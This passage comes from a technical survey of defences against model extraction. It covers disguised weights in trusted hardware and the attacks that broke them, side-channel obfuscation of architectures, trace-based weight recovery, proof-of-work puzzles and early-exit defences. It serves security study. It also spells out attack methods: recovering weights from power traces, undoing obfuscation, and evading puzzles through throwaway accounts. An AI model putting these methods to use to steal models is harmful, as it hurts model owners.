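DLModelExplorer identified as fake only 0.5% of the fake layers in models protected by DynaMO. On a phone, the average time for 1,000 inputs rose from 73.9 seconds without protection to 74.8 seconds with it.

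The drop in recovered weights overstates the protection. *DynaMO* compares the extracted weights with the originals, so a table of weights that the tool has read perfectly counts as a failure if the owner has multiplied it by 0.5. The attacker doesn't need the original scale, because a network assembled from all the weights in use, including those of the extra layers, gives the right answers.

The attacker could also adapt the test for fake layers to look for layers that multiply every value by the same number, instead of layers that can pass their input on unchanged. They could then merge that number into the next layer. The researchers ran only the original version of their attack.

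An owner who mainly wants to defeat programs that read model files can do so while saving computation. Zhou, Grundy and colleagues (2024), in *Model-less Is the Best Model*, remove the model file and turn the network into a self-contained compiled program, which developers can protect with ordinary methods for hiding code. On phone processors, this made the models 24.3% faster and reduced memory use by 36.0%.

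### Disguised weights and protected hardware

An attacker who can observe the whole calculation can also see the step that reverses the disguise. Some newer defences therefore carry out that step in a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that keeps its code and data hidden even from the device's operating system. This environment is too slow to run a large network by itself, so the owner disguises the weights and gives them to the graphics processor, which does the large multiplications. The trusted environment then corrects the results.

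Wang and others proposed one such scheme, ArrowCloak, in 2025. It multiplies each column of a weight table by its own secret number, adds a different multiple of one secret column v to each, and shuffles the columns. Suppose a column is (2, 1), its secret multiplier is 2, v is (1, 3) and the owner adds v once. The graphics processor receives 2 × (2, 1) + (1, 3) = (5, 5). For the input (1, 0), it returns 5. The trusted environment computes v's contribution, which is 1, subtracts it and divides by 2 to get 2, the same result the original column would give.

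Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (*Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, 2026) broke this scheme with an attack called ArrowRevelio. They assume that the owner fine-tuned a public model on private data and that the attacker knows which model. Fine-tuning usually changes each column's direction only slightly, so the attacker can look for columns whose directions are close to those in the public model.

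The attack works because every disguised column contains some multiple of the same v. When that shared part is large, the disguised columns vary most in the direction of v, and a standard calculation (singular value decomposition) finds it. The attacker removes this direction from both the public and the disguised columns, then pairs public columns with disguised ones by how closely their directions match. For each pair, the attacker estimates the secret multiplier and the amount of v, and undoes both. For a square table, the work grows with the cube of the width, so the attack takes about eight times as long when the width doubles.

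ArrowRevelio needs no queries and no training data. In six tests on image, language and image-generation models, it correctly matched 99.92% to 100% of the columns. On the classification tasks, the recovered models gave the same answers as the originals on 94.39% to 99.54% of test inputs, and their accuracy differed by at most 1.59 percentage points.

ArrowCloak's designers argued that undoing the disguise was as hard as learning with errors, a problem on which much modern cryptography relies. To prove this, they needed to show that anyone who can undo the disguise can also solve learning with errors. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues point out that the designers only rewrote their own problem in a similar form. The count of subsets in *MimosaNet* has the same weakness, since it shows that one way of solving the problem is slow but doesn't rule out faster ways.

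The owner can strengthen the disguise by using many secret columns instead of one. In a test on the text model BERT, the copy agreed with the original on 95.53% of inputs with 64 secret columns, but on only 48.05% with 512. The task has two possible answers, so 48% is no better than guessing. With 512 columns, the attack still matched 99.98% of the columns, but it could no longer recover their contents well enough to reproduce the original's answers.

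This protection requires a lot of computation. With r secret columns and a square table of width n, correcting the result takes 2r/n times as many multiplications as the original calculation. BERT's square tables are 768 wide, so the correction takes about 17% of the original work with 64 secret columns and 133% with 512. With 512, the trusted environment would do less work by multiplying by the original weights itself than by correcting the graphics processor's result.

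Many schemes also change their secrets regularly to stop an attacker from building up information about any one disguise. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can help the attacker. The paper describes the disguises in seven published schemes as combinations of four operations: shuffling columns, scaling them, changing a small share of the weights, and adding multiples of a few secret columns. Its attack, Collapse, compares at least four disguised versions of the same table. The attacker can separate the secret columns from the original weights because the secret columns change between versions and the original weights don't. Collapse then trains the result on at most 1% of the original amount of data.

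Zhou, Li and colleagues count an attack as successful if the copy's accuracy is within five percentage points of the original's. They report that the Collapse attack produces accurate copies of models protected by earlier defences, including ArrowCloak. They also propose a stronger disguise that mixes rows and columns together. Against this disguise, the attack's copies were on average no more accurate than copies made without seeing the disguised weights. But they tested it only against the existing version of Collapse, not one designed to undo the new mixing, and do not claim that it is secure in general.

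*Amulet* (2025) offers a proof that its disguised model would reveal no information about the original weights, however much computing power the attacker had. The network takes up to 4.8 times as long to answer as it would on an unprotected graphics processor, so d can be as high as 4.8. The proof doesn't cover what the attacker can learn by training a substitute on the device's answers.

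## Extra operations against attackers who observe the hardware

Protected hardware can stop an attacker from reading the weights directly, but it may still leak information through side channels. A trace is a recording of side-channel signals during one run of the network. The identical-answers argument doesn't cover an attacker who has traces, because an identity layer changes the trace even though it has no effect on the output. The chip still has to load the layer's weights, multiply by them and store the results.

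### What a trace reveals

Each type of layer leaves its own pattern in a power trace. According to *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a convolution appears as a series of repeated peaks and a ReLU as a sharp spike. In simple networks the attacker can count the layers by counting the patterns, though this is harder on chips that do many calculations in parallel. Timing and memory traffic reveal the layers' sizes. For example, if a layer writes 262,144 bytes and each value takes four bytes, it has 65,536 outputs, which could be 64 channels of 32 × 32 values.

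An attacker who knows the architecture can go on to recover the weights by guessing each one and checking the guess against the traces. Suppose that a chip multiplies the known inputs 1, 3 and 5 by a secret weight, and that its power consumption rises with the number of 1s in the binary result:

| Guessed weight | Products | Number of 1s |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3, 9, 15 | 2, 2, 4 |
| 4 | 4, 12, 20 | 1, 2, 2 |
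| 5 | 5, 15, 25 | 2, 4, 3 |

If the measured power is equal for the first two inputs and higher for the third, only 3 fits of the guesses compared. A guess of 6 would also fit, because doubling a binary number adds a zero at the end. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends guessing the first two weights together, using the sum of their products.

Real measurements are noisy, so the attacker needs many traces and picks the guess whose predictions correlate best with the traces. The attacker recovers the network layer by layer, as in query-based attacks.

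### How NeurObfuscator changes the trace

In *NeurObfuscator*, Li, He and colleagues (2021) built a tool that rewrites a network so that its trace suggests the wrong architecture. They assume that the attacker trains a neural network for sequences, called a trace reader, on traces from thousands of random networks running on the same type of GPU. Their strongest attacker, who sees the timing, memory traffic and cache use of every operation, trained trace readers that made almost no mistakes on unprotected random networks.

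They measure mistakes by the layer error rate:

layer error rate = edit distance between extracted and true sequences ÷ number of layers in the true sequence

The edit distance is the smallest number of layers the attacker would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the extracted sequence. If the sequence extracted from a four-layer network has two extra layers and no other mistakes, the rate is 2/4, or 0.5. The rate can exceed 1 because the attacker can wrongly report any number of extra layers.

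The tool can make eight kinds of change, including these four:

- Layer branching splits an operation into smaller ones. A convolution with 128 output channels can become two with 64 each, whose results the network then joins together.
- Layer widening duplicates some of a layer's channels and adjusts the next layer's weights to compensate.
- Selective fusion limits an optimisation in which the compiler merges a convolution with the normalisation and ReLU that follow it. Without the merge, the GPU runs them as separate operations, and they appear separately in the trace.
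- Schedule changes alter how the GPU divides a layer's work into blocks, which affects its timing and memory traffic.

The tool can also insert whole layers that do nothing, but these were a poor use of computation. An identity layer added 39% to 89% to the running time of the convolution before it, while splitting the convolution in two added 21% to 27% and preventing a merge added about 15%. When Li and colleagues allowed only one kind of change and 2% extra latency for the whole network, branching and selective fusion caused the readers to make more errors than inserted layers did.

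A genetic algorithm chooses the combination of changes. It starts with 16 random candidates, runs each on the GPU and calculates

score = layer error rate ÷ (ε + (added latency − allowed latency)²)

with both latencies as fractions of the original running time and ε as a small constant that prevents division by zero. The algorithm keeps the best candidates, combines their settings in pairs, makes random alterations and repeats this for about 20 generations. The formula penalises a network for being faster than the limit as well as slower, so it treats the limit as a target.

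On ResNet-18, the tool reached a layer error rate of 2.44 with 2% added latency, so the owner's factor d is 1.02. The rate corresponds to an edit distance of 44 layers, which is the number of corrections the attacker's version needs, not the number of layers the tool added. An edit distance can't exceed the length of the longer sequence, so the readers must typically have output at least 44 layers for a network of 18.

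A separate search found ways to disguise the sizes of individual layers. In one case, a convolution with 64 input and 128 output channels looked like one with 207 input and 93 output channels, and the disguise added 2% to that layer's running time.

These results are weaker than they look, because the readers had trained only on unprotected networks and the genetic algorithm picked the changes that caused those readers the most errors. A reader trained differently might not make the same mistakes.

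### Training on obfuscated networks

*NeuroUnlock* (Ahmadi, Alrahis and colleagues, 2022) tested an attacker who has a copy of the obfuscation tool, whose source code is public. The attacker generates random networks, obfuscates them and extracts their layer sequences from the traces. They then train a translation model, of the kind used for human languages, to turn each extracted sequence back into the original, without changing the trace reader.

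On 200 random networks protected by NeurObfuscator, the translator reduced the average layer error rate from 0.62 to 0.20, or from about six mistakes to two in a ten-layer network. Even before translation, the protection was weaker than in the ResNet-18 test. On four standard networks, it produced an error rate of 0.64 and added 37% to the latency. The GPU and the networks were different, but the gap suggests that the ResNet-18 result of 44 layers for 2% added latency is unusually good.

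Ahmadi and colleagues then proposed ReDLock, which randomly decides whether to apply branching, an identity layer or a layer of zeros to each layer. It generates 20 versions and keeps the one that causes the most errors in the trace reader's output. The translator could undo little of this, but the network took about twice as long to run.

*DNN-Alias* (Ahmadi, Alrahis and colleagues, 2023) tried to make a network's layers look alike instead of making them look like other layers. Its genetic algorithm minimises the standard deviation of the operations' running times and memory traffic, so it doesn't need a trace reader to score candidates. In one example, it reduced the standard deviation of running times in ResNet-20 by 32%, which still leaves considerable differences that an attacker could use. The paper's scoring formula multiplies the standard deviation by the squared distance from the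 latency limit. This would give a perfect score to any network exactly at the limit, however different its layers look, so the formula may not match what the tool computes.

The main test covered 700 random networks with a latency limit of 20%. Layer error rates ranged from 0.3 to 3.5, so the attacker could still read some of the networks fairly well. *DNN-Alias* summarises these rates with a value of 1.2 from a linear regression, compared with averages of 0.62 for NeurObfuscator and 0.73 for ReDLock.

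The next table gives the average layer error rates on VGG-11, VGG-13, ResNet-20 and ResNet-32.

| Defence | Trace reader alone | With the translator | Latency compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurObfuscator | 0.64 | 0.31 | 1.37 times |
| ReDLock | 0.74 | 0.64 | about 2 times |
| DNN-Alias | 1.8 | 0.9 | about 1.4 times |

(The introduction to *DNN-Alias* gives 1.1 instead of 0.9.)

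DNN-Alias's apparent lead may depend on the reader not having been trained on networks it protects. In the same experiment, the protected networks' actual layers differed from the originals by an error rate of only 0.1, so a reader that correctly identified every operation would recover nearly the whole original architecture without a translator. Most of the 1.8 error rate comes from the reader's mistakes on traces unlike those it was trained on. The obvious response is to retrain the reader on networks protected by DNN-Alias, but Ahmadi and colleagues do not describe such a test.

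The nearest recent evidence comes from an attack on a different secret, the images that a network was processing. Etim, Erol and Szefer (2026), in *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs*, recovered these images using sensors on the same programmable chip. As a defence, they replaced pixel values with similar ones that have a different number of 1s in binary. The replacement was the same for every image, and an attacker who retrained on altered images largely defeated it. The defence also reduced the accuracy of the victim's own model more than the attacker's. They conclude that a robust defence needs changes that are random or depend on the input, which agrees with the results for ReDLock.

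A defence can also randomise the order of the operations without adding layers. The defence in Guiga's thesis, *Software protections for artificial neural networks*, computes neurons in blocks that span several layers, in a partly random order, so the trace no longer shows one complete layer after another.

### What the wrong architecture costs an attacker

The layer error rate does not measure effort. It has to be combined with the accuracy of a model that the attacker trains on the extracted architecture. Li and colleagues left this combination for future work.

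Ahmadi and colleagues ran this test with VGG-11 on CIFAR-10. When they trained the architecture extracted from a network protected by NeurObfuscator, accuracy stayed near 10%, the level of random guessing. After translation, the model was only 1.4% less accurate than one with the original architecture. With DNN-Alias, the translated model was about 10% less accurate and took eight more passes through the data to converge. An attacker can therefore get nearly as many layers wrong as the network has and still end up with a model that works reasonably well.

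An attacker whose model won't train also knows at once that something is wrong, and can switch to a public architecture. In the experiments with adversarial examples, those made with the translated architecture fooled the NeurObfuscator-protected VGG-11 up to 75% of the time, while those made with an ordinary ResNet-34 fooled it 88% of the time and required no traces. Hiding the architecture therefore gives little protection against someone who wants to copy or fool a standard image classifier. It matters more against someone who wants the weights, because that attack can't start without the architecture.

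### Counting traces

For weight recovery, the usual measure of effort is the number of traces the attack needs. An attacker who owns the device can record as many as they have time for. At ten runs a second, 100,000 traces would take just under three hours. If extra operations make each run 10% longer, recording also takes 10% longer, so the model's owner gains nothing relative to the attacker unless the attack also needs more traces.

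The number of traces an attacker needs seems to increase quickly with ordinary depth. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* simulated attacks with noise-free measurements and counted the traces needed for a copy as accurate as the target. An 8-layer network took 5,000 traces and VGG-11 took 20,000, while 200,000 were not enough for ResNet-18, which has 21 layers to extract. Processing those 200,000 traces cost over $5,000 in computing. Within VGG-11, approximately recovering the second layer took 500 traces, the third 1,000, the fourth 2,000 and the fifth 5,000.

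The explanation for the increase suggests that adding an identity layer would not double the attacker's work. A trained classifier discards detail as it goes, so the values in its deeper layers vary less from one input to the next, making it harder for the attacker to tell the guesses apart. An identity layer passes its values on unchanged, so the layer after it should be about as easy to recover as before.

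Depth also mainly protects the later layers. The same simulations show that an attacker who recovers only the first few layers can keep them and train the rest with substantially less data than training the whole network would take.

Noise has a much greater effect. A small amount raised the number of traces needed for the 8-layer network from 5,000 to about 200,000. At a noise level estimated from an earlier physical attack, an attack using 12.24 million traces exactly recovered only 33.9% of the first-layer weights and 1.74% of the second-layer weights of a trained EfficientNet.

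Better attacks can lower these numbers. Horvath and colleagues recovered all 288 first-layer weights of a small network on an Nvidia GPU with roughly 100,000 to 300,000 traces per weight, where the earlier attack had needed millions. They summed the predicted signals of all the parallel calculations that use the same weight. By combining three such sums, they found one weight after just over 10,000 traces. This doesn't contradict the simulations, because their target used 8-bit integers and they set most inputs to zero. They also detected signals from a language model on another GPU from a metre away, through glass, but they recovered the 288 weights with a probe right next to the chip.

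### Parasites that change on every run

A fixed parasitic layer does not stop this kind of attack, as Guiga's thesis acknowledges. The attacker works through the network layer by layer from the input, so they can recover the parasite's weights like those of any other layer and move on to the next.

*Parasite*, by Chabanne, Danger, Guiga and Kühne, therefore places the changing parasites described earlier at the network's input, so that the attacker's predictions no longer match the trace.

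The researchers tested this in simulation on MobileNetV2, an image classifier for phones. They used 128 traces and perfect measurement conditions, which they call unrealistic. The noise level below is the standard deviation of the noise for a one-layer parasite.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 71.41% |
| Attacker's copy, noise level 0.01 | 71.41% |
| Attacker's copy, noise level 0.1 | 12.9% |

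The weaker noise distorted the recovered weights, more so in deeper layers, but the copy was still as accurate as the original. The stronger noise ruined the copy, but only for an attacker with 128 traces. If the distortions average out like ordinary measurement error, making up for ten times as much noise takes about 100 times as many traces, or 12,800, which is few for a physical attack. If the parasites all distort the input in a similar way, the distortions won't average out, and the attacker would need to model them.

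Random changes protect a network only if an attacker can't detect them in the trace. *MACPruning* (2025) randomly skips some of the less important multiplications in the first layer, which was supposed to make the number of traces an attacker needs grow exponentially. In *Double Strike* (2026), Casalino, Méndez Real and colleagues broke their own implementation of it. Skipped and completed multiplications left patterns of different length and shape, which the team used to cut up the traces, align the important multiplications and recover 96% of the important weights among the first eight of each neuron. Parasites drawn from a small stock could have a similar weakness if an attacker can tell from the trace which one is running and group the traces by parasite.

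Masking, a standard defence in cryptography, has a firmer basis. It splits each secret-dependent value into random parts and computes on each part separately, so that no single part reveals the value. *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks* (Dubey, Cammarota and colleagues, 2021) describes a masked neural network that resisted basic attacks using millions of traces. Its combined measure of chip area and delay was about five times that of an unprotected design, whereas the best NeurObfuscator result added 2% latency.

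## Computation that varies with the query: puzzles and early exits

The layers, decoy neurons and masked operations described so far add computation to every query. An online service can instead vary the computation with the client or the query. Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, make each client solve a puzzle before getting an answer, and the puzzles get harder as the client's queries reveal more. Luan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Neural Fortresses*, by contrast, spend less computation on suspected attack queries and return worse answers.

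### From a query to a puzzle

Proof of work is computation that a client has to do before a server will respond. It was first a protection against floods of unwanted requests. An email provider could ask for a small puzzle before each message, for example, which would hardly bother someone writing to a friend but would be expensive for someone sending millions of advertisements. Dziedzic and colleagues adapt the idea to a prediction service in six steps:

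1. The client sends a batch of queries.
2. The server estimates how much the answers would reveal about the training data (the privacy cost) and adds this to the client's running total.
3. It subtracts the total that an ordinary user would have reached after the same number of queries, and converts the difference into a puzzle time.
4. It sends the client a puzzle that should take about that long.
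5. The client solves the puzzle and returns the solution.
6. The server checks the solution, and the target model answers the queries.

To estimate the privacy cost, the owner uses PATE, a method from research on keeping training data private. The owner divides the training data into separate parts and trains one "teacher" model on each, 250 for MNIST and for SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and 50 for CIFAR-10. The teachers vote on each query, and PATE adds random noise to the counts. The privacy cost is low if the noise is unlikely to change the winner:

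chance of a different winner ≤ ½ × Σ erfc((n* − nᵢ) / 2σ)

Here n* is the number of votes for the winning class, nᵢ is the number for each other class, and σ is the size of the noise. The function erfc falls from 1 towards 0 as the gap between the counts grows. With 250 teachers and σ = 10, a vote of 240 to 10 gives a chance of about 10⁻⁵⁹, while a vote of 130 to 120 gives 24%. When the vote is close, the answer could depend on a few parts of the training data, so it reveals more about that data. The teachers' votes only set the difficulty of the puzzle, and the answer comes from the unmodified target model, so customers lose no accuracy.

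The puzzle time is aˣ, where a is 1.0075 and x is the absolute difference between a client's total privacy cost and an ordinary user's. The time therefore doubles with every 93 units of difference, and a client whose total is unusually low gets harder puzzles too. The privacy costs in the paper's results can't be used directly in this formula, because one MNIST attack ended 2,725 units above the ordinary user, which would multiply the time by about 700 million. The experiments presumably scaled or capped the difference.

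### The arithmetic of a hash puzzle

A hash function turns any text into a fixed-length string of bits that looks random. The server sends a text S, and the client looks for a suffix X such that the hash of the combined text SX begins with k zeros. Each bit is zero half the time, so a trial succeeds with probability 2⁻ᵏ and the client needs 2ᵏ trials on average. The server can check the result with one hash.

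Each extra zero bit doubles the work, so a hundredfold increase takes log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 more bits. The server can only add whole bits, so the nearest options are 6 (64 times the work) and 7 (128 times). The original version of the puzzle, HashCash, counted zeros in hexadecimal, where each one multiplies the work by 16. Five zeros usually took less than a second, six could take 20 seconds or more, and seven could take up to 511 seconds. Dziedzic and colleagues switched to binary for finer control.

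The time to solve a single puzzle is unpredictable because the standard deviation of the number of trials is about as large as the average. About one puzzle in twenty takes more than three times the average. Over 10,000 puzzles, the total time is typically within about 1% of its expected value, so the variation inconveniences an occasional customer more than an attacker.

### Which attacks the puzzles slowed

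Dziedzic and colleagues tested the defence on four datasets against eight attacks. The ordinary user in their tests sends unseen images from the same distribution as the training data, in random order. They tuned the puzzles to at most double this user's waiting time. The table gives the time for all queries with puzzles divided by the time without them. Neither time includes training the copy.

| Client | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | Accuracy of the CIFAR-10 copy |
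|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | 1.1 | 1.03 | 1.2 | 65.7% |
| MixMatch | 1.1 | 1.03 | 1.2 | 91.7% |
| Jacobian | 1.2 | 7.7 | 1.3 | 30.5% |
| DataFree | 19 | 4.8 | 9.2 | 87.2% |
| Knockoff (random queries) | 289 | 40 | 174 | 87.8% |
| CopyCat | 289 | 40 | 174 | 78.1% |

The puzzles most slowed Knockoff and CopyCat, which query with photographs unrelated to the target's task. The slowdown exceeded the "up to 100x" stated in the paper's abstract. DataFree generates artificial images and needs 2 to 20 million queries. The puzzles slowed it by a smaller factor, but its querying time on CIFAR-10 rose from under four days to 34 days.

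The puzzles added little time to the most effective attack, MixMatch, which trains on both labelled and unlabelled images of the same kind as the target's data. With 8,000 queries, it produced a CIFAR-10 copy that was 91.7% accurate, compared with 95.6% for the target, and the puzzles increased the querying time from 132 seconds to 163. MixMatch can work with far fewer queries on easier tasks. In another test, it needed only 100 labels to produce an MNIST copy that was 98.0% accurate, and querying with puzzles took about a second.

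Dziedzic and colleagues point out that an attacker may not be able to collect such images. That is probably true of medical scans but much less so of photographs of everyday objects, so the defence mostly penalises attackers who lack suitable data.

### Customers with unusual images

The same rule can penalise honest customers, because the server cannot directly observe a client's intent. On CIFAR-10, the Knockoff attacker queried with images from CIFAR-100, a set of similar small photographs of other objects. After 9,000 queries, its privacy cost was only 18% above the ordinary user's, but the querying took 161 times as long. A customer whose camera, lighting or subject matter raised the privacy cost by 18% could presumably face similar puzzles.

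Dziedzic and colleagues suggest setting upper and lower bounds if ordinary users differ widely. Wider bounds would protect unusual customers, but on CIFAR-10 a margin of 18% would also let the Knockoff attacker through. The paper's ordinary users all draw from a single dataset, so the experiments do not measure how many real customers would fall outside a given margin.

### Attackers who look for cheap queries

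An attacker who knows about the puzzles can try to choose queries with a low privacy cost. One adaptive attack in the paper, EntropyRev, picks the images that the attacker's copy classifies with the most confidence. This usually made the copy less accurate, because training on images it can already classify improves it little.

In a stronger attack, WorstCase, the attacker is assumed to know the exact privacy cost of every candidate query. If all the candidates come from the target's own distribution, these values are so similar that the attacker gains nothing by choosing among them and waits as long as an ordinary user.

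When an attacker queries with unrelated photographs, its choice of photographs can greatly affect how much the puzzles slow it down. Dziedzic and colleagues ran this test with a different measure of privacy cost, in which the most similar training images vote in place of the teachers. On SVHN, CopyCat chose photographs at random. Its querying took 1,131 times as long with puzzles as without, and its copy was 87.6% accurate. WorstCase chose from the same collection, but its querying took only 1.16 times as long, and its copy was 88.3% accurate. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, WorstCase's querying still took 333 and 646 times as long, respectively.

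Attackers normally can't calculate the privacy cost, because it depends on the private training data. But they might be able to infer it from the number of zeros in a puzzle, which the client sees before doing any work. An attacker could use throwaway accounts to request puzzles for many images, leave them unsolved, and then send only the images whose puzzles had few zeros from a new account. The paper does not test this.

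### Many accounts

Each account has its own running total, so an attacker can keep every total low by spreading queries across many accounts. Suppose each attack query adds 0.1 units more than an ordinary one. Taken at face value, the formula implies that after 10,000 queries from one account, the difference is 1,000 and the puzzle time has grown about 1,760-fold. If the attacker sends 100 queries from each of 100 accounts, the difference for each account is at most 10 and the time grows by at most 8%.

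Dziedzic and colleagues reply that the attacker still has to solve the puzzles on every account, which is true, but those puzzles would be easy. Their better answer, which they leave for future work, is to drop the running total and set each puzzle's difficulty by how much that query alone reveals. The number of accounts would then be irrelevant. This may be hard to do well on CIFAR-10, since the unrelated photographs are measured as revealing on average only 18% more per query than ordinary images. Puzzles hard enough to deter the attacker would also burden customers whose images happen to be ambiguous.

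Real campaigns do not fit the assumption of one account per attacker. Anthropic reports that whenever it banned an account in the proxy networks, a new one replaced it. Under this scheme, the new account's total would start from zero. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, the companies also spread their queries over several providers and used resellers that automatically hide who the user is. No single provider could then keep a complete total.

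Dubiński, Pawlak and colleagues (2023), in *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)*, propose a different defense for services that return embeddings, in which each account gets its own transformation of the output, such as a secret reordering of the numbers. A classifier trained on one account's transformed embeddings works almost as well, but an attacker can't pool the outputs of two accounts without learning how to convert one into the other. The service also adds noise that grows as an account's embeddings cover more of the possible range.

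With 100,000 queries from one account, this method reduced the CIFAR-10 accuracy of classifiers built on the stolen encoder from 68.1% to 12.0%. Splitting the queries between two accounts raised accuracy to 39.6%, but with six accounts it was 26.6%. The attacker spent the first 10,000 queries on each account learning the conversion, so ten accounts would have used up all 100,000. An attacker with a larger budget would have more queries left after this step. The method also doesn't work for outputs that are class names or text, because a service can't give each customer a different word for "cat".

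### What a puzzle costs in money

The puzzles use computing time, which is cheap. In the Knockoff attack on CIFAR-10, they added about 23.8 hours to the 30,000 queries, or about $18 at the $0.74 an hour that Tamber and colleagues paid to rent a GPU. The queries themselves would cost $30 at the 2022 price of $1 per 1,000. Under the general cost formula, a 174-fold increase in querying time therefore makes the attack only about 1.6 times as expensive, even before counting training. For DataFree's 20 million queries, the puzzles add about $540 to a bill of $20,000.

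An attacker can also avoid most of the waiting. Several machines can try different suffixes for the same puzzle or solve separate puzzles, although Dziedzic and colleagues describe HashCash as difficult to parallelise. They measured solving times with a Python program, and a faster program or a specialised chip would reduce them. A customer on an old laptop has none of these options, so a puzzle hard enough to deter an attacker with rented servers could take the customer intolerably long.

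*Proof of Spacetime as a Defensive Technique Against Model Extraction Attacks* (Fukuda, 2023) builds a separate version of the puzzle defence for a CIFAR-10 classifier and reports much less favourable results. Ordinary users waited 9.6 seconds per query and attackers waited 67 seconds, only about 7 times as long. The more expensive of the two attacks used 11.5 kilowatt-hours for 5,000 queries, which costs about 357 yen, or a few dollars, at the paper's electricity price.

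To save energy and reduce the advantage of fast hardware, Fukuda proposes that clients instead fill some storage with data and keep it for a set time. Under this scheme, attackers waited 72 seconds per query and ordinary users 6.1 seconds, and both used less electricity. A faster processor doesn't shorten the required time, but an attacker with enough storage can still wait on many accounts at once. Fukuda found the cost of storage negligible compared with that of electricity.

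A service could charge more money for queries that reveal more, as Dziedzic, Kaleem and Papernot (2022) mention in a blog post about their defence. The attacker's money would go to the owner instead of being spent on electricity, and fast hardware would give the attacker no advantage. The problem of honest customers with unusual images would remain.

### What the puzzles cost the owner

Checking a solution costs the owner almost nothing, but estimating the privacy cost is expensive. Dziedzic and colleagues timed the server on batches of 64 images:

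| Dataset | Prediction only | With the privacy cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.214 s | 0.464 s | 2.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.249 s | 1.031 s | 4.1 |
| SVHN | 0.250 s | 2.167 s | 8.7 |

The owner's factor d is therefore between 2.2 and 8.7 and applies to every query from every customer. The owner must also train up to 250 teachers in advance. The server does this estimation before the client solves a puzzle, so a client could waste server time by sending queries and ignoring the puzzles.

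The reported slowdowns for ordinary users seem to leave out the time spent estimating the privacy cost. The paper reports that 10,000 MNIST queries take 73.6 seconds without puzzles and 83.9 with them. According to the timings above, prediction alone would take about 33 seconds, and prediction plus the privacy estimate about 73, so the 73.6-second baseline appears to include the estimation already. Compared with an unprotected service, ordinary users would wait about 2.5 times as long on MNIST, 5.2 times on CIFAR-10 and 9.2 times on SVHN, well above the advertised limit of 2. The attackers' slowdown factors would rise in the same proportions.

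Simpler measures, such as how evenly the target's own probabilities are spread, add almost no time. But a client who receives the probabilities can calculate those measures too, which makes it easier to find queries that require little computation.

### Sending suspected attacks out early

*Dynamic Neural Fortresses* relies on early exits, which are small classifiers attached partway through a network. If an exit is confident enough, the network returns that exit's answer and skips the remaining layers. Luan and colleagues add four exits to a ResNet-34 and leave its original weights unchanged. The exits increase the number of weights by only 0.47%.

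Each exit has a threshold, by default 0.90, 0.92, 0.94 and 0.96. If the first exit gives an attacker's image a 0.93 probability of being a dog, the network stops there and answers "dog", because 0.93 is above 0.90. If the first two exits give a customer's photograph top probabilities of 0.60 and 0.80, and the third gives 0.97, the network stops at the third exit.

An ordinary early-exit network treats all images alike. Luan and colleagues instead train the exits to respond differently to two kinds of data, images from the owner's training set and artificial images from a generator that stand in for attack queries. Their training objective has two parts:

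- The first part controls confidence through entropy, which for ten classes runs from 0 when one class has all the probability to about 2.3 when all are equally likely. For the owner's images, training raises the entropy at the early exits and lowers it at the last one. For the artificial images, it does the reverse.
- The second part controls which information the exits use. For the owner's images, training keeps what helps to predict the class and discards other details. For the artificial images, it keeps the irrelevant details and weakens the link to the class.

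An attack query should therefore get an early answer that is confident but unreliable. In the tests, the exits separated the two kinds of query only partly:

| Where the network stopped | Ordinary queries | Attack queries |
|---|---|---|
| First exit | 5.4% | 54.9% |
| Second exit | 33.8% | 0.8% |
| Third exit | 52.9% | 9.1% |
| Fourth exit | 6.4% | 26.3% |
| End of the network | 1.5% | 8.8% |

Most attack queries left at the first exit, but 35% reached the fourth exit or the end, compared with 8% of ordinary queries. Luan and colleagues argue that the late answers are poor training data too, because the defended network's training also weakens the link between features and classes at the later exits.

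### Worse answers for less computation

On CIFAR-10, the unprotected network took 10.1 seconds to process the test queries. The protected one took 6.4 seconds for ordinary queries and 5.4 for attack queries. The twofold gain in efficiency therefore applies to attack queries, while the gain for ordinary ones is about 1.6-fold. The owner's factor d is around 0.63 for ordinary customers, so the defence saves money. Much of this saving probably comes from the early exits, which an owner could add without any defence.

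The defense makes the attacker's copy less accurate. In the CIFAR tests below, the attacker queried the network with generated images and trained a ResNet-18. In the CUB-200 tests, which cover 200 bird species, the attacker queried with unrelated photographs and trained a ResNet-50.

| Target and type of answer | No defence | Best earlier defence | Dynamic Neural Fortresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, probabilities | 87.4% | 51.7% | 53.9% |
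| CIFAR-10, labels | 84.7% | 76.9% | 76.5% |
| CIFAR-100, probabilities | 58.7% | 29.6% | 18.0% |
| CIFAR-100, labels | 72.6% | 59.3% | 53.0% |
| CUB-200, probabilities | 55.5% | 24.3% | 15.3% |
| CUB-200, labels | 31.3% | 29.4% | 16.0% |

The paper reports an improvement of up to 12% over the best earlier defence, which matches the 11.5-point improvement on CIFAR-100 when the service returns probabilities. The improvement on MNIST was larger, at 29 points or more. But in two of the CIFAR-10 tests, MeCo, an earlier defence that perturbs the inputs, kept the copy's accuracy lower. When the service returns only labels, the CIFAR-10 copy is still 76.5% accurate.

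These results don't give a value for the attacker's factor a, because Luan and colleagues do not report how many more queries an attacker would need to match a copy of the unprotected network. The attacker had 20 million queries for CIFAR-10 and 200 million for CIFAR-100, and the copies were still improving as the number of queries rose.

Ordinary users lost little accuracy. It fell from 94.9% to 94.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 81.2% to 80.1% on the bird images, and rose by two points on CIFAR-100. A customer with unusual images is worse off than under the puzzle defence, because they may get a wrong answer with high stated confidence and no warning, rather than a slow but correct one.

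The exit depends on the query, not the account, so an attacker gains nothing by spreading queries over thousands of accounts. Suitable images are more likely to get an attacker round the defence. Luan and colleagues tested the Jacobian attack, which starts from a few real images and alters them, and is weak even against an unprotected network. The copy's accuracy fell from 56.6% to 40.6% when the network returned probabilities, and from 49.9% to 44.2% when it returned labels. An attacker with thousands of images like the customers' own would get the same accurate answers as the customers, as MixMatch does under the puzzle defence.

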